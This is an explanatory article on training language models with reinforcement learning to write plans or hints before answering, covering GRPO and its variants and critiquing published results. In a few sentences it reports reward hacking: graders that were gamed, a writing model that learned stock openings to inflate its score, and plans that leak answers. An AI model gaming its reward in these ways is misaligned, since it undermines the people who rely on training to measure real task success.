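# Reinforcement learning with intermediate reasoning scaffolds: how it is trained and how it fails

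## Scaffolds, outputs and group-relative training

Methods for reinforcement learning with intermediate scaffolds train a language model to write a plan, outline, hint or chain of reasoning before writing an answer that builds on it. During training, the model makes several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The usual algorithm in open research is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Most published experiments apply it to open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and simulated tasks.

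### A plan and then an answer

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It might begin with a plan to count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, and subtract the multiples of 15, which would otherwise be counted twice. It then carries out the plan, finding 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5 and 6 of 15, and answers 47.

The plan is the *scaffold*, text that a model writes or receives before the final output to guide that output. The *output* is the final part, here the 47, and only this part determines whether the attempt succeeded. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including both scaffold and output. The *policy* is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every point in a text the model gives each possible next token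 a probability. Training on this question changes those probabilities for tokens in both the plan and the answer.

One model can write both the scaffold and the output in a single rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did this with a prompt that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Two models can also divide the work, with a *scaffold writer* producing the plan and a *solver* reading it and producing the output. (Papers also call the scaffold writer a planner, abstraction generator, hinter or engineer, and the solver an executor.) The scaffold can also come from outside, for example as a few lines of a reference solution. It then accompanies the task only during training, and the model must later work without it. This choice determines which weights a reward can change. A single model learns planning and answering in the same weights, a pair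 of models can learn together or one at a time, and with an outside scaffold only the solver learns.

The simplest reward for the example is 1 if the output is 47 and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, one that depends only on the output. A short program can compute it. For a coding task, the program runs tests instead.

The plan has no answer key of that kind. Another model might count the numbers that divide by neither 3 nor 5 and subtract those 53 from 100, which is just as good. A terse plan may be plenty for a strong solver and useless to a weak one. And a bad plan can precede a right answer, because the solver got lucky or paid the plan no attention. One natural yardstick is *uplift*, the solver's success rate with the scaffold minus its success rate without it, but measuring it takes many extra rollouts, and a "plan" that simply states 47 would do splendidly on it. (That defect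 is *leakage*.)

Many training runs therefore score only the output and apply that reward to the plan as well. Others add a *scaffold reward* for some property of the scaffold itself. *DeepSeek-R1* used two mild ones. The first rewarded putting the reasoning inside its tags and had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek added the second after an earlier model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It rewarded the proportion of words in the target language and slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to grade the reasoning because it had seen such graders lead to *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises without the task getting done.

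### Starting before the rewards start

Reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy already does some of the time, so if the model never reaches 47, there is no success to strengthen. Many projects therefore begin with a *supervised warm start*, training the model to imitate example rollouts before introducing rewards. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, puts this step first, before any adjustment to the reward.

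DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a warm start, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. The model learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of "cold-start" examples in a readable, conversational style, trained the model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning. It then did more supervised training, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), followed by a second round of reinforcement learning.

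Without a warm start, the scaffold's format can itself sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models the same mathematics questions with and without DeepSeek's reason-then-answer prompt, before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks with no prompt format and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 33.1% to 7.9%. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, the smaller model scored near 40% with every format. That is about 32 points above its starting score with DeepSeek's prompt, but only about 7 points above its starting score with no prompt format, so most of the apparent improvement was recovery of accuracy lost to the prompt. Evidence that training taught a model to use a scaffold therefore needs to include the model's score before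 training, in the format that works best for it.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A reward of 1 is a more useful training signal when the model nearly always fails a question than when it nearly always answers correctly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, accounts for this with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the expected reward at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes that network to save computing resources. Instead, the model tries each question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average.

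One round of training on one question goes as follows.

1. The policy writes G rollouts for the question. These form the *group*.
2. The grader gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. The quotient is the rollout's *advantage*.
5. It raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, within limits that a *clip* sets.
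6. A penalty pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model.

In symbols, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

with

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(i,t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(i,t)}$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

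$$D_{i,t}=u_{i,t}-\log u_{i,t}-1,\qquad u_{i,t}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,t)}{p_\theta(i,t)}$$

The symbols mean:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the groups that the policy samples for them.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $i$ numbers them. $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, scaffold included, and $t$ numbers those tokens.
- $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ its advantage.
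- $p_\theta(i,t)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$ after reading the question and the rollout's earlier tokens. $p_{\mathrm{old}}(i,t)$ is the same probability from the copy of the policy that wrote the rollouts, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(i,t)$ the same from the reference model.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is how many times likelier the token has become since the rollout was fresh.
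- $C_{i,t}$ is what the token contributes through its advantage, and $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip. The function $\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$ returns $\rho$ if it lies between the two limits and the nearer limit if it does not.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It depends only on $u_{i,t}$, the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

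The advantage $A_i$ has no token index $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the plan or the answer. This causes much of the later trouble with credit assignment.

Suppose four rollouts for the counting question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This uses the standard deviation formula that divides by G. Software that divides by G − 1 gives ±0.87, which changes nothing important.) If only one rollout succeeds, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) stress in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the advantages sum to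 zero, as they do in both cases here, so one rollout's advantage can rise only if others in its group fall.

The clip exists because one batch of rollouts is often used for several updates, and after the first update the policy is no longer the model that generated the text. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has an advantage of +1 and a starting probability of 0.10. Once updates have raised its probability to 0.12, the ratio is 1.2, the clipped term stops growing, and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With an advantage of −1, this happens when the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the token with the positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still acts to raise its probability. With one update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect.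 Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives this as the default case, and DeepSeek's original experiment also made one update per batch.

The KL penalty acts over a longer timescale. D is 0 when the policy and the reference give a token the same probability, about 0.31 when the policy has halved that probability, and about 0.19 when it has doubled it. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

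### When every rollout earns the same

If all four rollouts reach 47, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards from such a group don't change the policy, though the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts. Training therefore misses differences in quality between the scaffolds. Four failed rollouts might contain three hopeless plans and one excellent plan that ended in an arithmetic slip, and an outcome reward would treat them as identical.

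The success rate determines how often this happens. If the policy solves a question with probability p, all G rollouts agree with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a question the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. At the common group size of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at 64, 17% still would not. In the recorded attempts, 11.2% of the problems were either never or always solved, so by this formula no group size would help with them. These figures are for one fixed model. During training, the proportion of problems that give no signal changes, and it tends to rise as the model masters its questions.

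They also proved that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update on one question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction that points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one. The update is therefore scaled up most when half the group's rollouts are right. The proof leaves out the clip and the KL penalty, and covers only the first update after sampling.

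A trainer can discard a silent group and sample another question, or change the rollouts' chance of success, for example by adding hints when every rollout fails.

### From DeepSeekMath to current practice

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO in February 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training, with 64 rollouts per question and a trained reward model as the grader. The resulting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO became famous a year later with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 16 rollouts per question and rule-based rewards. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has several hundred billion parameters, so this result does not show how well the same method would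 work on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Two revisions in March 2025 changed how GRPO averages. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so if two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty. Liu and colleagues argued that this teaches a model to write at greater length when it is wrong, and that the growth in reasoning length during training, which people had taken for deeper thought, was partly an artefact. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead. In a trial on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO. The scaffold is usually the longer part of a rollout, so GRPO's length bias mostly affects how scaffolds grow.

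Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Even with this extra weight, GRPO favours groups split evenly between successes and failures, though less than Dr. GRPO does. By the identity above, if the directions are equally long, a group of eight with one success gets about two-thirds of the push of an even split under GRPO and about 44% under Dr. GRPO. It is unclear whether the extra weight on hard questions does harm. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of the questions reached a success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, though each simulated "policy" was a single adjustable number, not a language model.

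The other revision, *DAPO* (2025), came from a group at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. *DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in the group together, so each token counts equally whatever the length of its rollout. It also discards groups in which every rollout is right or every one is wrong, and samples more until the batch is full again. Finally, it raises the upper limit of the clip from 0.2 to 0.28. With the old limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The old limit therefore holds back the unusual moves that training would need to find, such as a new way to open a plan.

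*DAPO* reports AIME 2024 accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B as changes were added to GRPO one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Accuracy rose to 36% with truncated rollouts ignored, 38% with a higher clip limit, 41% with a graded penalty for excessive length, 42% with the loss averaged over pooled tokens, and 50% with groups discarded when all their rollouts received the same reward. The last change appears to have helped most, but its eight-point gain may partly reflect the order in which the changes were added.

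Both revisions set the KL penalty to zero. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a trained reward model remains accurate, and that a program checking answers is accurate everywhere. This argument is convincing for the output, but the program doesn't check the scaffold. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the scaffold's wording close to ordinary language.

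By 2026 "GRPO" usually refers to a mixture of these. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source training library, sets β to 0 by default and does not divide by each rollout's length. The *TRL documentation* describes leaving out the KL term as common practice. EasyDeL and the library described in Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, both also open source, default to DAPO's averaging and still divide by the group's standard deviation. Some libraries can also discard uniform groups. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, for instance, has a built-in function for this. The defaults of open libraries are weak evidence of what the closed laboratories run.

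| | GRPO, 2024 | Dr. GRPO, 2025 | DAPO, 2025 | Usual open-source settings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over tokens | Within each rollout first | Divides by a constant | Pools all tokens | As in DAPO |
| Divides by standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clip limits | Same on both sides | Same on both sides | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | Same on both sides unless set otherwise |
| KL penalty | β = 0.04 | None | None | None |
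| Groups with equal rewards | Kept, no signal | Kept, no signal | Replaced | Replacement optional |

Newer variants mostly change the clipping. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. Verma credits this with preventing collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. GSPO's clip limits are also much smaller than GRPO's. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) used 0.0003 and 0.0004 for GSPO and 0.2 for GRPO. CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 project, caps the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. SAPO, which SWIFT's *Loss Types* documentation lists alongside CISPO, gradually reduces a token's influence.

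In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Both models scored near 41% before training. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO with pooled averaging and DAPO with only its higher clip limit both reached 55.8%, and Dr. GRPO reached 57.0%. On Qwen3-8B the order reversed, with GRPO at 57.0%, DAPO at 56.6% and Dr. GRPO at 56.2%. Training with any of these rules added about fifteen points, while the choice among them changed the score by only about one. A one-point gain over a GRPO baseline is therefore not enough to show that a scaffold helped.

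## One model that writes the plan and the answer

When one model writes the whole rollout, it is prompted to put its plan inside one pair of tags and its worked solution inside another. A program can then separate the two parts and score each one.

Training usually begins with a supervised warm start, on plans that a larger model has written for several thousand solved problems. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a program checks the answers and a second scorer may rate the plans. The scores add up to one reward per rollout, so the plan and the solution still share a single advantage. (Some methods compute separate advantages for the two parts.)

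The tags are easy to vary. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), for example, adds a section before the plan, where the model works out what the problem requires, and trains all three sections with ordinary GRPO. Deciding what a plan should be rewarded for is harder.

### Rewarding resemblance to a reference plan

One option is to compare the plan with a plan known to work. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025), from Google and Arizona State University, takes its reference plans from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote five candidates for each training problem in GSM8K and MATH. A verifier graded each plan from −100 to 100. The team kept plans that scored at least 80, had a model carry them out, and threw away those that led to a wrong answer. This left 6,586 of about 7,500 problems in GSM8K and 10,000 of 12,000 in MATH.

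The second filter improved the results. Qwen3-8B scored 83.3% on GSM8K and 22.7% on AIME problems when trained on GSM8K plans that had passed only the verifier. It scored 87.1% and 32.1% when the plans had also produced the right answer. Evidently, a plan can pass a strict verifier and still be poor training data.

During reinforcement learning, each rollout earns

$$R = S(\text{plan},\text{reference plan}) + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]$$

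Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the two plans and is instructed to give 1.0 only if they are nearly identical, 0.5 if they share key ideas but differ significantly, and 0.25 if they share some concepts but take fundamentally different approaches. A correct answer is worth 2, so a correct rollout always earns more than an incorrect one.

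A problem can have more than one good plan, but the reward favors the reference plan. Suppose the reference plan for the earlier counting question adds the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5 and subtracts the number of multiples of 15. A rollout instead counts the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtracts that count from 100. On the judge's scale, its plan would score about 0.25, so the rollout gets a reward of 2.25, while a correct rollout with the reference plan gets 3.

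GRPO can turn that mild penalty into a large one, because it uses only the differences in reward within a group and divides them by their spread. If four rollouts all reach 47, three by the reference route and one by the other, the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 2.25. The advantages are +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. Under a plain outcome reward, a lone wrong answer among three right ones would get the same −1.73. Giving the similarity score a smaller weight wouldn't help, because the differences and their spread would shrink by the same factor.

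When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness has more influence on the update. With rewards of 3, 2.25, 1 and 0.25, the unusual but correct rollout, which earns 2.25, gets an advantage of +0.59. The damage therefore depends on how often the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong. A model that solves every question with probability 0.84, roughly Qwen3-4B's level on GSM8K, would produce such groups about half the time with four rollouts per group, and more often if some questions are harder than others. In those groups, the update depends only on resemblance. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them, so when all four rollouts fail, a push towards a plan that has worked before may help a weak model.

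The team ran GRPO only on GSM8K, for one pass through the data with four rollouts per question, which took about 26,000 calls to the judge. The baseline was GRPO with the answer reward alone. Adding the plan score raised GSM8K accuracy from 19.9% to 28.4% for Gemma-3-1B and from 84.3% to 86.6% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen's gain amounts to about 30 of the 1,319 test questions. On 933 problems from AIME contests, Gemma rose from 0% to 3%, and Qwen fell from 17.7% to 15.2%.

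Gemma's gain on GSM8K is large, but it may not come from planning itself. Unlike the answer reward, the similarity score gives Gemma information about the methods of Gemini, a much larger model. Rewarding similarity to Gemini's worked solutions might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

The bigger improvements in the abstract of *PLAN-TUNING*, about 10 points on olympiad problems and 12 on AIME, come from supervised training of larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. On MATH, Qwen3-8B scored 53.2% after training on ordinary worked solutions and 73.8% after training on plans followed by solutions. It scored highest, 79.4%, when one copy was trained to write only plans and the original model carried them out. The plans may have been excellent, or training on worked solutions may have damaged the model's mathematics, a problem the plan-only version avoided because its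 solver was not retrained. The original models' scores would help distinguish between these explanations, but the results table omits them.

### Rewarding the plan's success rate

A plan should be judged by whether it helps, and PTA-GRPO, the method proposed in *PLAN THEN ACTION* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring this. The model writes a plan and then several independent solutions that all start from it. The plan's score is the share of those solutions that reach the right answer. Several are needed because one success or failure may be luck. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of average for plans that a separate agent carries out in a highly random environment.

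Before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Dou and colleagues found that it did worse when it followed its own plans than when it reasoned step by step. Plans from OpenAI's o1 improved its results, so the small model could evidently use a good plan but couldn't reliably write one. They therefore started with supervised training on 10,000 problems from OpenThoughts, an open collection of worked solutions. The much larger Qwen3-235B had condensed each solution into a plan.

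In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes $m$ plans for a question and $z$ solutions for each plan. Solution $k$ from plan $i$ gives the answer $\hat y_{i,k}$, and the correct answer is $y$. The plan's success rate $s_i$ and its reward $P_i$ are

$$s_i=\frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{z}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{i,k}=y],\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s_j}}$$

The second formula is a softmax, which turns the success rates into positive shares that add up to 1. (The paper writes it without the sum, and this is the natural reading.) The whole rollout then earns

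$$R_{i,k}=P_i+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{i,k}=y]+F_{i,k}$$

$$F_{i,k}=0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{format correct}]+\alpha\exp\left(-\frac{|L_{i,k}-T|}{T_{\max}-T}\right)$$

$F_{i,k}$ rewards the right tags and a length $L_{i,k}$ close to $T$, the length of the shortest correct rollout for that question. The constants $\alpha$ and $T_{\max}$ set how large the length bonus is and how quickly it fades.

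The experiments used four plans with three solutions each, or 12 rollouts per question. Suppose the plans lead to three, two, one and zero correct answers. Without the format and length terms, the advantages are as follows.

| Right answers from the plan | Plan reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.38 | +1.19 | |
| 2 of 3 | 0.28 | +0.85 | −0.69 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.20 | +0.61 | −0.94 |
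| 0 of 3 | 0.14 | | −1.11 |

A plain outcome reward would give every correct rollout here +1 and every wrong one −1. PTA-GRPO penalizes a wrong solution less when its plan usually leads to a correct answer.

However, the plans would get much of this credit from the sampling alone, without the plan reward. Each plan appears word for word in three rollouts, so the update to its tokens reflects the average of three advantages. With a plain outcome reward, those averages would be +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1. The plan reward strengthens them only a little, to +1.19, +0.34, −0.42 and −1.11. It also narrows the gap in advantage between a right and a wrong solution to the same plan, from 2 to about 1.55.

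The softmax partly explains why the effect is small. Dou and colleagues added it to exaggerate the differences between plans, but with four plans and success rates between 0 and 1, it shrinks them. A plan that always works and one that never works differ by 1 before the softmax and by at most 0.30 after it.

Three solutions per plan also give only a rough estimate of how often the plan works. If a plan works half the time, its three solutions will all succeed or all fail in one case out of four. More solutions per plan would sharpen the estimate but take more compute or leave room for fewer plans. Dou and colleagues gave both PTA-GRPO and plain GRPO 12 rollouts, so training took about as long with either method. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight H200 GPUs took 44.9 hours with PTA-GRPO and 44.7 with GRPO. However, PTA-GRPO's 12 rollouts cover only four plans, while plain GRPO could try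 12.

They trained four models on 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) across MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PTA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 14.77 | 30.98 | 31.85 | 33.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.73 | 49.04 | 50.45 | 53.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.63 | 76.85 | 74.77 | 77.19 |
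| Qwen3-14B | 82.07 | 81.95 | 82.38 | 83.09 |

PTA-GRPO has the best average every time, but its lead over GRPO is 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and only 0.3 on Qwen3-8B. When Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average fell from 53.01% to 52.34% without the format reward, to 49.86% without the plan reward, and to 41.74% without the supervised stage.

A later version of the paper reports 58.46% accuracy for the full method on the same model, so its figures can't be mixed with the ones above. In that version, accuracy rose from 52.73% with one solution per plan to 56.27% with two and 58.46% with three. This seems to support sampling several solutions per plan, because with only one, the plan's score just repeats that solution's outcome. But if the number of plans stayed at four, the runs with two and three solutions per plan also had two and three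 times as many rollouts, which could also explain the gain.

### Writing without an answer key

No program can check whether an essay is right. *LONGWRITER-ZERO* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer check with three scorers. The first compares the text's length with a suitable range for the request, as estimated by another model, QwQ-32B. The second is a reward model for writing quality, built from Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences between pairs of texts. The third checks for exactly one thinking section followed by one answer section, and penalises repetition.

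These scores have different scales, and in a simple average the one with the widest range would dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore normalised each score within the group, computed an advantage from each, and averaged the advantages:

$$A=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}}+A_{\text{writing}}+A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

This gives the three equal weight, but it has the same side effect as the similarity score. If four texts differ only trivially in length, the normalisation turns that difference into a full-sized advantage.

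The prompt includes instructions to plan the piece, consider its audience and style, and review its ideas before writing. None of the three scorers rates the quality of this thinking, and the reward requires only that the thinking section exists. Anything else the model learns about planning has to come from how the planning affects the final text.

To measure what thinking contributed, Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model once with this prompt and once with a prompt that asked for the text directly. The thinking version started with writing scores near zero, because it first had to learn the format, but later overtook the version without thinking. Its thinking grew longer during training, then levelled off. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests, it reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 1221, against 668 without thinking. That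 gap corresponds to winning about 96% of direct comparisons.

On WritingBench, where a critic model grades texts from 1 to 10, the same two models scored 8.12 and 8.04. Wu and colleagues caution that WritingBench's small critic may be easy to exploit and that its tasks are mostly formal documents. But Arena-Write's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they had built the writing reward model, so it may favor the same features that training rewarded. The policy did learn shallow ways to raise its reward, such as stock openings. Human raters compared the finished LongWriter-Zero with two other companies' models, but not the thinking version with the direct one. Thinking probably helped, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

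The final model also had extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, which raised its Arena-Write rating from 1221 to 1447. About 1% of that text, or some 300 million tokens, consisted of thinking samples from the earlier thinking model. So despite the "Zero" in its name, it had a kind of warm start.

Others do reward the thinking in open-ended writing. *R2-Write* (2026) rewards noticing problems and revising, but only when a judge scores the final text above zero, so the model earns nothing for tidy reasoning that leads to a bad result. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the condition. Its model answers questions by searching documents, and its plan lists the sub-questions to look up. The plan earns a reward only when the final answer shares no words with the correct one. Rollouts that are at least partly right are therefore judged on their answers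 alone, and the model can still learn from failed rollouts.

### What each reward can and cannot detect

| | *PLAN-TUNING* | PTA-GRPO | LongWriter-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan earns a reward for | Resembling a reference plan | Leading to right answers | Having the right tags |
| Main cost | Reference plans, and a judge call for every rollout | Fewer different plans per group | A 72B reward model for the final text |
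| A good but unusual plan | Can lose reward | Keeps its reward | Keeps its reward |
| Every answer in the group is right | Resemblance decides the update | The plan reward gives no signal | Does not apply, since texts get graded scores |

PTA-GRPO's plan reward is the only one of the three that depends on what happens when a model uses the plan. But it also depends on the model's current ability, so an excellent plan that the model can't yet carry out scores zero. A plan that leaks the answer would score three out of three. The reward doesn't measure uplift either, because PTA-GRPO compares plans only with one another. If the model did slightly worse with every plan for a question than with no plan, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did with its own plans before training, the reward would still favour the least harmful plan.

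### How much comes from the warm start

In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the supervised stage accounts for most of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 32.73% before this training, 45.03% after supervised training on worked solutions, and 47.43% when those solutions came with plans. The GRPO baseline apparently started from the version without plans, so PTA-GRPO began 2.4 points ahead. It finished 4.0 points ahead, which means reinforcement learning added only about 1.6 points to the lead. Qwen3-8B scored 77.46% after the supervised stage with plans and 77.19% after the full method, so all of the method's small lead over GRPO was there before reinforcement learning began.

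*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) separates the two sources more carefully by comparing supervised training on ordinary worked solutions with training on the same number of tokens of examples that state a strategy first. Before any reinforcement learning, the strategy-trained versions of three models scored 4.5, 5.2 and 0.2 points higher than the versions trained on ordinary solutions. After both versions received the same GRPO training, the leads were 2.9, 3.1 and 1.7 points. PTA-GRPO finished within one point of plain GRPO from the strategy-trained versions on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, PTA-GRPO averaged 58.78% and plain GRPO 58.37%. The comparison comes from a team with a competing method, but its results fit Dou and colleagues' own results on Qwen3-8B.

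The examples needn't come from a stronger model. In the later version of PTA-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.37% with plans it had condensed from the worked solutions itself, compared with 58.46% with the large model's plans. Qian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-3B to summarise the documents it found, and then to plan. They used 4,500 of its successful rollouts as the warm start for other models. Three target models scored an average of 1.4 points higher with these examples than with the same number from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

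Qian and colleagues had tried rewarding plans without a warm start on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most failed to learn. Some had too little variety in their rollouts for a plan to appear, some trained well for a while and then collapsed, and some couldn't yet combine what they found with their plans. A warm start of one round of supervised training dealt with all three problems. Across 12 models, the full method beat a version without plans by an average of 5.3 points on questions that need several searches. But the version without plans had no warm start, so some of that gap may come from the warm start. Removing only the plan reward lowered the score by 1.7 points on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and by 2.5 on the instruction-tuned version.

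Reinforcement learning can also contribute more of the improvement than supervised training. In *GRPO with State Mutations*, Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write test plans for hardware designs. A second model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, turned each plan into a test, and the main measure was how often that test correctly passed a sound design. This rate rose from 15.7% before training to 18.2% after a supervised stage with about 1,500 examples, then to 27.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The second model stayed fixed throughout, so the improvement had to come from the plans.

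## A separate model that writes the scaffold

In the hardware experiment just described, one model wrote test plans and another, which stayed fixed, turned them into tests. Using separate models allows the scaffold to have its own reward. The solver is rewarded for reaching the right answer, and the scaffold writer is rewarded when the solver succeeds after reading its text. The scaffold and the solution then have separate advantages, whereas they would share one if they belonged to the same rollout.

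This setup is a cooperative game between the model that writes the scaffold and the model that solves the problem, and either or both can be trained. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh et al., 2025) trained both. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) froze the solver and trained only the writer.

### Rewarding the writer for the solver's success

RLAD is short for "RL with abstraction discovery". An abstraction is a brief note about a technique, fact or pitfall that might help with the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The advice in the writer's note is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors, illustrated with a different number. The solver then applies the idea to 2025.

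For a question $x$, the writer produces a scaffold $z$, and the solver reads $x$ and $z$ and produces a solution $y$. The rewards use $\mathrm{Acc}(x,y)$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

$$R_{\text{writer}}(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{solver}}(x,z,y)=\mathrm{Acc}(x,y)$$

$\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over the solutions the solver might write after reading $z$. Training estimates it from a few samples, as in PTA-GRPO. If three of four solutions are right, the writer earns 0.75 for the scaffold, and the solver earns 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the four solutions.

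The writer needs a warm start before reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write abstractions for the training problems, and had the weaker GPT-4.1-mini try each problem with and without them. They then trained the writer to imitate the abstractions that raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate. The later reward is the plain success rate rather than the improvement over trying the problem without an abstraction.

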